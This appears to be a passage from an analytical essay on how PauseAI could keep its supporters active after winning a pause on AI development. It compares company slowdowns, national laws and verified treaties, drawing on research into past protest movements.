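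Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, describes the pause as a simple demand that unites the movement. He says the real product is a large group of people who understand catastrophic risk and could support other policies, such as an international AI agency or verification methods. PauseAI could therefore campaign for those policies after winning a pause. But it would have to do what Mothers Against Drunk Driving did and persuade people who had joined for one demand that the demand was only part of a larger job.

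PauseAI's leaders list five ways their movement could fail, including violence by people associated with it and drift from its purpose, but they don't list losing members after a win. They have also published three possible annual budgets, of $300,000, about $1 million and about $3.5 million, and none mentions a reserve for the period after a pause. That omission is understandable, because the group was four months from running out of money when it published them. Still, planning ahead of a win for a drop in donations would be cheaper than rebuilding afterward.

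Their methods of organizing may help more than their stated plans. They want each organizer to train others, and they give volunteers specific responsibilities. They cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. He found that ties to other participants and earlier activism distinguished the volunteers who went from those who withdrew better than strength of belief did. By that reasoning, PauseAI's French group, which has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff, is better prepared for a quiet year than a large online chat group would be. But McAdam studied who took part in a dangerous campaign, not who stayed active after a campaign had won.

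PauseAI also borrows from the organizer Bill Moyer, whose Movement Action Plan divides activists into four roles. The plan also has eight stages, and in the last one a movement that has won extends its success and resists a backlash. PauseAI's leaders use the roles but don't discuss that stage. Research on past protests gives them further reason to discuss it. Meyer found that nuclear protest faded when officials seemed able to manage the danger, and Heaney and Rojas found that antiwar crowds shrank when a friendlier party took power. A pause supervised by a new federal agency, under a president who supported it, would meet both conditions.

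### How much pressure each kind of pause needs

The three kinds of pause differ mainly in who can end them and how easily supporters could tell that they had ended.

| | Who could end it | What outsiders could check | What supporters would have to keep doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company slowdown | The company, at any time | Whatever it publishes or lets evaluators see | Press every leading company, all the time |
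| National law | Congress and the president, or officials who declare the review system ready | Official reports, court cases and leaks | Defend the law's budget, its limit on computing and its enforcement |
| Verified treaty | Any major government that withdrew or cheated | Inspectors' findings | Keep support in several countries, especially when one threatens to leave |

A company slowdown needs the most pressure because nothing else keeps it going. It is also the kind of pause most likely to make people relax while development continues. Campaigners can limit that effect by saying how small the concession is, as the researchers did in the carbon-tax experiment and Häggström did with his 14 days.

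A national law could survive with fewer active supporters, because the Senate rules and presidential veto that make it hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal. The greater risk is that Congress would keep the law but refuse to fund its enforcement, as a House committee voted to do with the drunk-driving technology mandate. A law that applied only in the United States would also be vulnerable if opponents could persuade people that China had refused a deal and seemed determined to race. Even Lifland would resume development in that case, though as slowly as possible.

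A verified treaty would take the most pressure to win but probably the least to maintain in an ordinary year. The INF Treaty of 1987 outlasted the marches against nuclear missiles by three decades, even though the movement that had demanded it became far smaller. When the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, no mass movement was left to object. PauseAI's leaders also point out that countries agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, though the United Nations declaration on cloning isn't binding and few companies stood to make a fortune from cloning people. An AI treaty would have to hold while many companies and governments wanted what it banned. Its supporters might need only a small expert staff in most years, but they would have to be able to organize mass protests if a country tried to leave.
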